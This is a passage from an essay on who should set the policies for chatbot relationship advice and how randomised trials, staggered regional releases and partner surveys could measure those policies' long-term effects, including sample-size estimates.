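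At present, the companies set these policies, though Anthropic has experimented with asking the public. In 2023, about 1,100 Americans contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on how a chatbot should behave (Anthropic, 2023). They agreed on most statements, and the company turned the results into 75 principles for training a model. But Anthropic left out statements that divided the participants, including one that put the common good above individual preferences and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The consultation therefore didn't settle how a chatbot should weigh individual against collective interests, which is the most important question here, and Americans could not have settled it for the rest of the world.

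Elected governments have a better claim than companies to speak for the public, but a government worried about falling birth rates might want chatbots to keep couples together. If users choose for themselves, their partners and children have no say. Specialists in domestic violence could reasonably set minimum safety standards, while users decide how blunt the adviser should be and how much weight it should give to family.

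### Measuring what a policy does

Since the faulty update of April 2025, OpenAI has said it is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, not just whether people like an answer in the moment. To measure this for relationship advice, researchers would need to follow people for months or years.

Researchers could recruit volunteers who agree to be randomly assigned to one of two answer policies, such as withholding verdicts or giving frank opinions. Both policies would include the same safety advice, and anyone who seemed to be in danger would leave the experiment and get the best help available. Researchers could ask participants a week, six months and two years later whether they were still with their partners, whether they were glad to have stayed or left, and whether they felt safe. A single early survey could mislead, because relief at leaving may come within days and money problems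 only later.

This study would miss most effects on other people, such as the losses in the demanding-friends example. To detect those, researchers would have to compare towns. Suppose the chatbot advises 25% of people in some towns and 75% in others to drop the friend, and everyone follows its advice. Average well-being would then be half a point lower in the towns where 75% got that advice.

A staggered release would be simpler. A company could introduce a new policy in some regions six months before the rest. If it chose those regions at random, researchers comparing them with the rest wouldn't face the doubts that surround the studies of Brazilian television. Individual users wouldn't have consented, but that is easier to defend if the company already planned to release the policy everywhere. Six months may also be too short for norms to change.

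These studies would have to be large. Suppose 4% of couples separate each year and a new policy raises this to 4.4%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 39,000 couples in each group. If they assign whole towns to a policy, they need more, because couples in the same town tend to be alike. With m couples per town and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the number needed is multiplied by:

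*1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

With 2,000 couples per town and a correlation of only 0.001 between couples in the same town, the design effect is about 3, so researchers would need about 60 towns in each group.

Surveys should also include partners, but contacting them can be dangerous. If researchers ask the husband who checks his wife's phone how a chatbot's advice has affected him, he learns that she has been consulting one. They could instead recruit couples before either partner asks for advice, then question both separately about the relationship without mentioning any chatbot conversations. Couples who agree to this are probably happier and safer than average. To learn about the others, researchers could compare how many people contact refuges, helplines and family courts in regions that got the policy early and regions that got it late.
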